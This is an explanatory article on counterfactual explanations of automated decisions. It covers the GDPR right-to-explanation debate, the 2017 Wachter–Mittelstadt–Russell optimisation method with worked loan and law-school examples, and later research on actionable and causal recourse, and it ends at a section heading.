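# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

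## The dispute over a right to explanation, and the 2017 proposal

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of which input values would have had to differ, and by how much, for the system to give another result. In the standard example, a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. She learns one way the decision depended on her circumstances without learning how the software works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) and proposed that organisations offer such explanations to people subject to their automated decisions.

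The black box of the title is a decision system whose workings are too complex or too secret for the people it affects to understand. Secrecy is the simpler problem, since a legislature could order a bank to publish its model, but publication would probably not help a rejected applicant much. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples, and no single parameter stands for "income too low". The leading networks of 2017 had more than ten million parameters, while a person can hold about seven items in working memory. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a complex network. They took three obstacles to transparency from the researcher Jenna Burrell: companies conceal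 their procedures, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of optimising over very many variables does not match the way humans reason. The third obstacle remains even when a company discloses its procedures and the reader is an engineer.

### What the GDPR provides

The dispute concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entered into force in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It gives rights to the data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes and about whom it makes decisions. It places matching duties on the controller, the organisation that determines how and why the data is processed. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, so the exact extent of each duty mattered.

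Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give people information when it collects data from them, or within a month if it got the data from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for information at any time. All three articles use the same phrase to require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in any automated decision-making, along with its significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

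Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, Article 22(3) still requires the controller to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision, that is, demand that the controller review or revoke it.

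None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, which repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost exactly and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they are not legally binding.

### 2016 and 2017: two readings of the text

Goodman and Flaxman, writing for machine learning researchers, said that the regulation "will also effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let users ask why an algorithm had reached a particular decision about them. They made the legal argument only briefly. In a later version for *AI Magazine*, they changed "will" to "may".

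Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) soon replied that the regulation contained no such right, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper dated December 2016. They first distinguished two kinds of explanation. A lender can describe how its credit scoring works in general, including the kinds of data it considers, the criteria it applies and the purpose of a score. It can also explain why a particular applicant got her score, by giving the features that counted in her case and their weights. The lender can give the general description before or after a decision, but the individual explanation only after. Public discussion had assumed a right to the individual explanation, so they looked for a legal basis for it in three places.

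Article 22(3) of the GDPR was the obvious place for a right to explanation, but it doesn't include one. Wachter and her co-authors argued that legislators left it out on purpose. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" in the binding article. The Council's 2014 draft moved the wording to a recital, where it stayed in the final text. Recital 71 could not create the right, because the European Court of Justice had held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

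Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that Articles 13 and 14 could not require an explanation of an individual decision, because the controller must give its notice before making one. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, since a person can invoke it after a decision. For this article they relied on wording and precedent. It repeats the language of the notification duties, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had contained a similar right of access, and the few courts to consider it had mostly granted some account of how the system worked in general and little or nothing about the individual case, often to protect trade secrets. The three concluded that the GDPR gave people what they called a "right to be informed" instead. But they admitted that the wording of Article 15 could not settle the question alone, and that a future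 court might read an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both papers had neglected the most important provision. Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information about the logic of a decision, which they considered a right to explanation, whatever its name. They proposed a functional test of "meaningful", under which the information must be understandable to a person without technical training and must at least let her exercise her other rights, such as contesting a decision or working out whether she has a discrimination claim. They also accused Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi of defining the right narrowly, rejecting the narrow version, and then giving a lesser name to the kind of explanation they had found in the law. They feared that a company's lawyers would cite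 the title of that paper in the first case to come to court.

Selbst and Powles objected on technical grounds to the distinction between explaining a system and explaining an individual decision. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output. Anyone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data can therefore also explain the decision about her. This is correct, but neither side believed that the GDPR requires a complete account. The open question was whether a partial description, such as a list of the variables a lender uses, counts as meaningful when it doesn't show an applicant why she was rejected. Selbst and Powles accepted that such a list might help her check for errors, but they didn't consider it much of an explanation.

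The drafting history is the sceptics' best evidence, but it concerns Article 22. It is much weaker against an argument based on Article 15, where the sceptics themselves expressed some doubt. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, also took the more generous view, arguing for a right to "legibility", and pointed out that with machine learning even the controller may not understand its own system. The courts took years to reach the question. According to Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, the EU's highest court "arguably confirmed" the right in its 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

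### A way round the dispute

Two of the sceptics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, then joined the computer scientist Chris Russell on a proposal that did not depend on which side of the dispute was right. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* accepted *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* on 5 December 2017 and published it on 10 May 2018.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell identified four barriers to any right that would require explaining a model's internal workings. First, the GDPR contained no such binding right. Second, even a binding right would cover few cases, since it would apply only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Third, complex models are technically hard to explain, and the explanation may mean little to a layperson. Fourth, data controllers have reasons to keep their models private, namely to protect trade secrets and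 the privacy of other people in the data, and to prevent applicants from gaming the system.

All four concern the inner logic of the system. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell responded by asking what a person wants an explanation for. If she wants to act on it, she may need to know only how the result depended on facts about her, and a controller can report this without describing the system's inner logic.

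Their formal definition is roughly as follows. The system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If *V* had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the system would have returned score *p*′. In the loan case, *V* is income, *v*₁ is £30,000, *v*₁′ is £45,000, and the two scores are refusal and approval. Many statements fit this form, since an income of a million pounds would presumably also have secured the loan. The ideal statement changes the values as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the person gets the other result. Closeness depends on a distance function, a rule that gives a number for how far a changed set of inputs is from the original. The computation searches for inputs that make this number small while changing the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell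 did not insist on the single closest world, because several different counterfactuals may serve a person better, particularly if the closest one involves something she cannot change.

The vocabulary comes from philosophy. David Lewis analysed "if A had been so, B would have been so" as true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. Some theories of knowledge add a sensitivity condition, under which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to say that *q* helps to explain a person's belief that *p* if she would not believe *p* if *q* were false. For example, someone may think a man trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains the belief even though it has no bearing on his honesty. Likewise, a counterfactual about a lender's model describes how the model's output depends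 on its inputs, and one can state it without a theory of what makes people repay loans.

Most research on explaining machine learning at the time instead fitted a simple model to imitate the complex one near a single case. Wachter and colleagues compared this to telling a driver which way is north, which works for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts north may double back. In a worked example with one variable, raising the variable increased the score in some simple models and lowered it in others, depending on how wide a range they were fitted over. A person who wants to know whether a pay rise would get her the loan cannot tell which range to trust.

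### Understanding, contesting, altering

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set three aims for an explanation. It should help the data subject understand why the system decided as it did, contest the decision, and see what to change to get a better one in future. They checked each aim against the GDPR and found little support for it there.

The provisions relevant to understanding a decision are Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. On Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's reading, these require only a general overview for a general audience, which a privacy notice might provide. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of European data protection authorities, took a similar view in its guidelines, which called for a description of the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". A counterfactual goes further because it concerns the individual case. It also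 meets Article 12's requirement for concise and intelligible information, and it discloses no one else's data and very little of the model. This argument depends on the narrow reading of Article 15. On Selbst and Powles's reading, the controller already has a duty to provide meaningful information about the decision, and a counterfactual would be one possible way to fulfil it.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a binding right to contest an automated decision, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found no duty to give them the information they would need to use it. Articles 13 to 15 refer to the first and fourth paragraphs of Article 22 but not the third, so a controller may not have to tell people that the right to contest exists. It was also unclear what contesting a decision would involve. A human might make a new decision without considering the algorithm's output, or might take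 that output into account. The system might also make the decision again, with or without human supervision. Reasons for the original decision would be useful in all of these cases except the first.

The most concrete benefit is help in finding errors in the data. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate records, but the controller need not say which records influenced a decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have got her the loan knows to check first the income the bank has on file, and if the figure is wrong, she has grounds to have it corrected. She still does not know why the bank's model gives income the weight it does, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accepted that finding this out would take a technical explanation. A wrong entry elsewhere in her file may also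 have counted against her without appearing in the counterfactual.

Wachter and colleagues found no provision for helping people alter future decisions. The nearest thing was a remark in the Working Party's guidelines that drivers might find tips on lowering their insurance premiums useful. Yet this is often the help a rejected person most wants, because many unwelcome decisions are based on accurate data, which leaves nothing to contest. A counterfactual can serve as advice, such as to reapply when earning £45,000. The advice holds only if the model stays much the same in the meantime, or if the controller freezes it for that person. They suggested that a controller could contractually commit to granting the loan to anyone who met the stated terms within a set period. They also recognised that one change in a person's life often brings others. Someone who raises her income by switching careers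 also changes other things the model may use, such as her time in the job, so the promised result may not follow. Counterfactuals that vary several inputs at once can reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### "Unconditional" explanations, and what they leave out

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell called their counterfactuals unconditional because they wanted controllers to drop the GDPR's conditions. A person would get one whenever she asked, whether the decision was good or bad, whether or not a human had taken part, and however large or small the effects. The authors most wanted to drop the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had warned that even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22. The Working Party answered in its draft guidelines that a token gesture by a human would not be enough. But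 a decision by a loan officer who has real authority and usually follows the score could still fall outside the article, even though the applicant would have the same wish to know why she was refused.

The controller would compute counterfactuals when making a decision, or keep a copy of the model to compute them later. The authors preferred an automated service that individuals or trusted auditors could query, but did not settle who would pay for it. The scheme does not oblige controllers to take part. The authors argued to businesses that counterfactuals cost little to produce and, with a reasonable limit per person, reveal few secrets and create few opportunities to game the system. They thought adopting the scheme was better than waiting years for the courts to rule.

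Wachter and colleagues conceded that such a minimal explanation will not suit every purpose. It does not show how a system works overall, and they wanted research on fuller kinds of explanation to continue for cases where that matters. It also provides no statistical evidence about whether a system treats groups fairly, which requires large-scale analysis of many decisions. If a single counterfactual changes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race, a legally protected attribute. That is evidence of possible discrimination, though not proof that anyone broke the law. A counterfactual that leaves her race unchanged does not show whether race affected the decision, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends. An applicant whose race lowered her score could still receive a statement that mentions only her income.

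## How the 2017 paper computes a counterfactual

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, also called weights, to fit known results. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues run much the same optimisation the other way round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's inputs until the network gives the result she wanted. The search looks for the inputs *x*′ that make this total as small as possible:

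*λ* · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the list of the person's actual inputs and *x*′ is the altered list. The trained model is *f*, so *f*(*x*′) is the score for the altered inputs, and *y*′ is the target score. The first term is the squared gap between these two scores, which is zero when the altered inputs get the target score. The second term is the distance from *x* to *x*′. The number *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily missing the target counts relative to distance.

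The full formula minimises over *x*′ and maximises over *λ*. If *x*′ misses the target, raising *λ* can make its total arbitrarily large, so the solution is the closest input that hits the target. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) starts from the simpler problem of minimising the distance subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′ and derives the formula from it.

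A computer cannot make *λ* infinite, so Wachter and colleagues solve for *x*′, check the score, and, if it is still too far from the target, increase *λ* and repeat. Starting with a huge *λ* would make the distance almost irrelevant, and the search might return inputs far from the original that happen to hit the target. SLDS LMU's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs) Methods & Discussion*, a set of university lecture slides, lists the lack of a principled way to set *λ* among the method's limitations.

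Within each round, Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, moves *x*′ in small steps that reduce the total. It can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step increases the total even though a better solution exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

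### Measuring distance

Income in thousands of pounds and years in a job have different units, so a distance function needs some way to compare them. Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ on a variable. For variable *k*, one takes the median across the dataset, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those gaps:

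MADₖ = median of |*X*ₖ − median(*X*ₖ)|

Suppose five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £170,000. The median of these differences, the MAD, is £10,000. The standard deviation is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the one high earner. The MAD would be the same if that person earned £50,000.

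The recommended distance adds up the absolute change in each variable, divided by that variable's MAD:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Mathematicians call a sum of absolute differences an L1 or Manhattan distance, because it resembles the length of a walk along a street grid. Changing any variable by one MAD adds 1 to the total. Wachter and colleagues called this distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each use. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) still includes it among the distances for judging counterfactuals that language models propose for their own decisions.

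### An invented loan example

In this invented example, a lender's model gives each applicant a score of 0.1 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 0.2 × savings (in thousands of pounds) + 0.2 × years in the current job, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5.8. An applicant with an income of £30,000, savings of £2,000 and four years in her job scores 3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 4.2, which is 1.6 below the threshold.

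She could make up the shortfall with any one of the three variables. If the MADs are 10 for income, 2 for savings and 3 for years in the job, the distances are:

| Change | New value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income + £16,000 | £46,000 | 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 |
| Savings + £8,000 | £10,000 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| Job + 8 years | 12 years | 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67 |

The shortest way to reach the required score is to change only her income. Each extra point of score takes 1 unit of distance through income, 2.5 through savings and 1.67 through time in the job, and these rates stay the same however large the change. The counterfactual is therefore that she would have got the loan with an income of £46,000.

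Minimising a squared distance spreads the change across the variables, because the first small change to any variable adds almost nothing to the distance and each further change adds more than the last. With the unweighted squared distance, the answer is about £1,800 more income, £3,600 more savings and 3.6 more years in the job. If one divides each change by its MAD before squaring, the answer still alters all three variables, by about £10,500, £840 and 1.9 years respectively. The L1 distance keeps the list of changes short because it uses absolute values instead of squares. In a neural network it only tends to do so, because the effect of changing each variable depends on the current values of the inputs.

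In the example, raising *λ* brings the result closer to the target. With *λ* at 1, the search stops at an income of £41,000 and a score of 5.3, because raising income further would add more to the distance than it would subtract from the penalty for missing the target. With *λ* at 10, the search stops at £45,500, and at 100 it stops at £45,950, which is close enough for most purposes.

### The law school and diabetes experiments

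For their main test, Wachter and colleagues used a survey of American law students. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives its size as 21,790 students at 163 law schools. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students, so there was a known bias to look for. Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network with three inputs: race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the LSAT entrance exam. It predicted a student's first-year average grade, on a scale where 0 is the average student. They report that the network had 941 weights, but the layout they describe, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, would have 521. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0.

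Wachter and colleagues first used the unweighted squared distance, which produced counterfactuals with impossible values for race. The data code white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the optimiser can give the variable any value, and its results included 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Capping the variable between 0 and 1 would rule out −1.0 but still allow 0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore solved the problem twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer solution. This is easy with one two-valued variable, but Verma and colleagues point out that it scales badly. Five variables with four values each have 1,024 combinations.

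With race fixed in this way, the results for three of the students were as follows:

| | Actual inputs and score | Unweighted squared distance | Squared distance scaled by standard deviation | L1 distance weighted by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | GPA 3.1, LSAT 39.0, white; 0.17 | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4, white | GPA 3.0, LSAT 34.0, white | GPA 3.1, LSAT 34.0, white |
| Person 3 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, black; −0.77 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |
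| Person 5 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white; −0.57 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, white | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1, white | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, white |

A GPA of 8.4 is absurd on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and Person 2, who is not in the table, got −1.6. According to *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022), the middle half of these students had LSAT scores from 33 to 41 but GPAs from only 3 to 3.5. The unweighted distance counts one point of GPA the same as one point of LSAT, so an enormous change in GPA adds little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the GPAs back into the normal range, and the weighted L1 distance leaves them unchanged.

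The formula divides by the MAD, which is zero when more than half of a dataset has the same value. This is a problem for race, because the same 2022 paper reports that 88.2% of the students are white. Wachter and colleagues do not explain what scale they used for race.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the last column into sentences. Person 1's reads, "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score (0)." Person 3 would have an average predicted score if she had an LSAT of 33.5 and were white. Person 1's predicted score was already above average, so the sentence describes how to get a *lower* one, with five points fewer on the exam. A target of 0 was convenient for a demonstration, but someone in Person 1's position would not ask how to reach it.

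Both black students in the test, Persons 3 and 4, got counterfactuals that changed their race to white. This is evidence that the model depends on race, because changing race adds to the distance. If the new LSAT score had been enough by itself, the counterfactual without the race change would have been closer, and the search should have returned it. The inference requires the closest counterfactual, or one very near it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan applicant who receives a slightly more distant counterfactual that differs from the closest only in gender. She would conclude that her gender had counted against her when it had made no difference. Since the search can stop at a local minimum, whoever runs it should switch race back and rescore the inputs before drawing a conclusion.

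The three white students' sentences mention only the LSAT, although they come from the same network as the sentences that mention race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant. Testing whether a decision is independent of race requires asking, as Kusner and colleagues do, whether it stays the same when one changes the person's race.

The second experiment used eight medical variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, to predict the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage. It used a similar network and a target risk score of 0.5. Wachter and colleagues used the weighted L1 distance and kept every variable within the range found in the training data. The three published counterfactuals each change one or two variables. Person 1, for instance, would have a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into the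 test were 154.3. The paper does not give the women's actual values, so a reader cannot judge the size or direction of the changes. The method produced short statements from eight inputs, but the experiment does not show that a patient or doctor would find them useful. The search also treats the variables as independent.

### Adversarial perturbations

Researchers in computer vision were already solving nearly the same problem for another purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that changes a classifier's output. DeepFool, an algorithm from 2016, searches for the smallest such change to an image. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw it as encouraging for their proposal because efficient methods for very large networks already existed.

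In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues proved that for a linear model, with suitable settings, the 2017 method and DeepFool return exactly the same point. Both change each input in proportion to its weight. The unweighted squared distance did the same in the loan example, where weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 gave changes of 1.8, 3.6 and 3.6. On real data about bail and income, the two methods largely agreed on which inputs to change most, with average rank correlations above 0.9. But Pawelczyk and colleagues used ordinary Euclidean distance throughout, so their result does not cover the weighted L1 distance that the 2017 paper recommends.

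Wachter and colleagues argued that standard adversarial attacks make tiny changes to very many variables, which is useless as an explanation, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They therefore warned that whether a counterfactual describes a possible world matters at least as much as how close that world is to the actual one. They did not think counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers until researchers knew more about what separates real images from impossible ones.

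Freiesleben explains that images are the harder case because the training examples cover only a tiny part of all possible images, so the nearest image with a different label probably lies where the model had no training data. Models of a few meaningful variables usually cope better with unfamiliar inputs, and changing only one or two variables tends to preserve the relations among the rest. Tables of data can also produce unrealistic counterfactuals, as the GPA of 8.4 shows. Capping each variable, as in the diabetes experiment, would have prevented that value but would still allow impossible combinations of individually possible values.

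Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent and say the difference is whether the features mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income does and a single pixel does not. Freiesleben replies that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be, so a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which has no bearing on whether she will repay. His distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to lending, where there is often no agreed correct answer for a hypothetical applicant. The computation does not distinguish a sound route to approval from a mistake in the model.

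### The comparison with LIME

Wachter and colleagues' main example of a local approximation is LIME, a method from 2016. It makes many altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original case. A setting called the kernel width determines how quickly that weight falls with distance.

The width corresponds to the range that mattered in Wachter and colleagues' one-variable example, in an appendix where they fit straight lines to a wavy score curve. In the example, somebody wants a score of −10 or below. One line, which matches the curve exactly around the starting point, reaches that target at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two others are flat and give a score of 0 for every input. A fourth reaches the target at an input near 0.9, which is a local peak of the curve. The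 counterfactual is 2.15, where the curve itself reaches the target.

They drew this curve to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the problem arises, but later work has found it in real data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records with 20 variables, a slight change of width could alter LIME's coefficients considerably. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) says there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width. Some newer versions of LIME, such as OptiLIME, set it automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes OptiLIME as balancing stability against accuracy.

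Counterfactuals also depend on an arbitrary choice, the distance function. Changing it completely changed the law school results, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also finds that the choice has a significant effect. If the search has converged, even a poor distance function yields inputs for which the model gives the stated score, whereas a poor kernel width can yield a false prediction about the model. But a counterfactual guarantees the score only at a single point, so on a curve as uneven as the one in the appendix, a person who overshot 2.15 might find her score back above −10. Wachter and colleagues accept that the two methods are generally not comparable, since someone who wants to know the local slope would learn nothing useful from a counterfactual.

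LIME has the practical advantage of needing only the model's outputs. The 2017 search uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each input, and computing them normally requires access to the model itself. Verma and colleagues list the method as needing gradients and working only for differentiable models, which excludes ordinary decision trees. The applicant doesn't need access to the model, but whoever computes her counterfactual normally does, and that will usually be the lender or an auditor with the lender's permission. An outsider who could only submit inputs and see scores would need another optimiser, such as the gradient-free Nelder–Mead algorithm that SLDS LMU uses to teach the method.

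## From 2019: turning counterfactuals into advice people can follow

Software companies adopted counterfactual explanations within a year of the 2017 paper. Google released its What-If Tool, an interface for examining and comparing machine learning models, in September 2018, and later added counterfactual explanations to its cloud services. The University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* also lists IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock as adopters. The university produced that document to show the influence of Wachter's research, so it probably presents the uptake favourably. According to the document, Google intended the What-If Tool for developers, product managers, researchers and students. The document gives no example of a rejected applicant who received a counterfactual and acted on it.

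Researchers took up the idea too. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and name the 2017 paper and a 2020 paper by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan as influential works on generating counterfactuals. The 2020 paper introduced DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), software that returns several different counterfactuals for the same person. There are now enough methods that researchers write software to compare them, such as CARLA (2021) and *RecourseBench* (2026).

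Much of this research concerns recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision in future by changing something about her situation. The 2017 paper aimed to help people do this, which requires more than a true statement about the model.

### Changes a person can make

Two of the law school counterfactuals of 2017 changed the student's race, which is informative about the model but useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, kept such changes out of the search. They allowed only actionable changes, meaning those the person concerned can in fact make, and looked for the cheapest:

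minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *x* is the person's inputs, *a* is a list of changes to them, and +1 means approval. *A*(*x*) is the set of changes someone with those inputs could make, and whoever runs the search has to specify it. In one experiment, age could not change, education could only increase, and counts of months had to stay whole numbers.

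The method handles linear models, like the invented lender's, and moves each input along a grid of allowed values. This makes the task an integer program, for which standard solvers either find the best answer or prove that none exists. Solving it took less than a tenth of a second per person. The proof is an advance on the 2017 search, which may miss an actionable change that exists. If the solver finds nothing, the person has no recourse within the permitted changes, and a lender can discover this before using the model. Ustun and colleagues also complained that the 2017 method considers only changes observed in the training data, but they seem to have misread it, since it produced a GPA of 8.4.

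Ustun and colleagues used their solver to audit credit models, measuring difficulty in percentiles. A difficulty of 0.25 means that a person must change at least one input by 25 percentiles or more to be approved. One audit used 150,000 credit records. They trained one model on a full sample and another on the same sample without people under 35, because young adults often lack the credit history that would put them in a lender's data. Both models approved 10% of people. Among young adults, the median difficulty of recourse was 0.14 under the model trained on the full sample and 0.66 under the other.

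Another audit covered 30,000 credit card customers. Adjusting a standard setting that makes a model use fewer inputs barely affected its accuracy, but nearly doubled the median difficulty of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. This happened because the model used an input recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can change. Ustun and colleagues suggested asking instead whether they had defaulted recently.

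Other researchers also required that the suggested state be one that real people occupy, a property usually called plausibility. FACE, a method that Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, searches for a route to approval through regions of the data that contain many people. But a change can be possible and common and still be bad advice. For example, one of the lists of changes that Ustun and colleagues computed for a 28-year-old includes being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never.

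### Four hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that such advice depends on four assumptions that its advocates rarely state. Selbst, a legal scholar, had defended the right to explanation in 2017.

A person following counterfactual advice has to change an input through some action, and that action may change other inputs too. A loan applicant who needs a higher income can move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, or wait for a raise, while her length of employment grows. If her counterfactual mentions only income, she may change jobs and then fall short on length of employment, which she did not know the lender used.

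It also assumes that the spread of values in the lender's data shows how changes in different inputs compare. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders, one whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another whose data equate it with $10,000. The two could give the same person different advice. The same can easily happen in the invented loan example, where the MAD of income was £10,000 and the shortest route to approval was a £16,000 pay rise. If another lender used the same scoring formula but its applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD of £5,000, the pay rise would have a distance of 3.2 and eight more years in the job a distance of 2.67. That lender would tell the applicant to stay in her job until she had been there for 12 years.

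The assumption that a decision is separate from the rest of a person's life can just as easily be wrong. For example, someone about to move to a job with better health insurance should not turn it down just because a lender values length of employment.

Lastly, the advice assumes a model that stays the same, responds to each input in one direction only, and gives only a yes-or-no result. A model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target loses the benefit. Lenders also set interest rates, and a counterfactual for a high-interest loan may not show how to get a cheaper one.

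Barocas and colleagues did not measure how often these assumptions fail, and the 2017 paper had anticipated some of the trouble, including that a pay rise may involve a career change. The most awkward problem they raise is that the remedy requires information a person may have good reason to withhold. A lender would sensibly measure a change by the money, time and effort it would take that particular person, but to do this it would need to know about her health, family and plans.

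### Setting a value and intervening

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats the inputs as independent, and they gave reasons for leaving out causal models. Someone checking her records can reasonably treat errors in different entries as independent. Accurate causal models are also hard to build and explain. Wachter and colleagues thought it extremely challenging for a controller to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another and then explain this to a layperson. They accepted that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, might benefit from such a model.

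The argument about errors works when the aim is to contest a decision. If the bank's file gives the applicant's income as £30,000 when she earns £46,000, correcting that entry leaves the others unchanged, so the counterfactual gives her new score exactly. The argument does not apply to advice, because a real pay rise affects other things in her life.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore proposed replacing counterfactual explanations with recommended interventions. The method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on the others, which one can use to work out what follows when one of them changes. Suppose the applicant in the loan example saves a quarter of any extra income. In thousands of pounds, the equation for her savings is:

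savings = 0.25 × income + *u*

The term *u* stands for everything else that affects her savings. Her present income of 30 and savings of 2 imply that *u* is −5.5. An intervention on income replaces whatever equation determined her income with a fixed new value. The savings equation and *u* stay the same, so the equation gives her savings at the new income.

Each extra £1,000 of income now adds 0.1 to her score directly and 0.05 through savings. She is 1.6 points short, so a rise of about £10,670 is enough, not £16,000. She ends up with an income of £40,670 and savings of £4,670. The 2017 search would reject this point because the two changes add up to a distance of 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the larger rise in income alone. But she only has to make the income change herself, which has a distance of about 1.07.

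If she instead intervenes on savings by selling her car and banking £8,000, the savings equation no longer applies. Her income remains £30,000 because income does not depend on savings in this model.

The same reasoning can show that advice will fail. If the £10,670 rise requires a new job, her years in the job fall from four to zero, her score is 5.0, and the lender refuses her again. She would also score 5.0 if she took a new job at £46,000, as the original counterfactual suggests, and reapplied before saving any of the extra money. If she stays in her current job and gets a raise after two more years, a raise of £8,000 is enough.

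In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) accept the causal argument and conclude that counterfactuals computed without a causal model are mainly useful for auditing. That seems right for advice, but it doesn't answer the other objection from 2017, because somebody still has to know that she saves a quarter of her extra income and not a tenth.

### When the lender retrains the model

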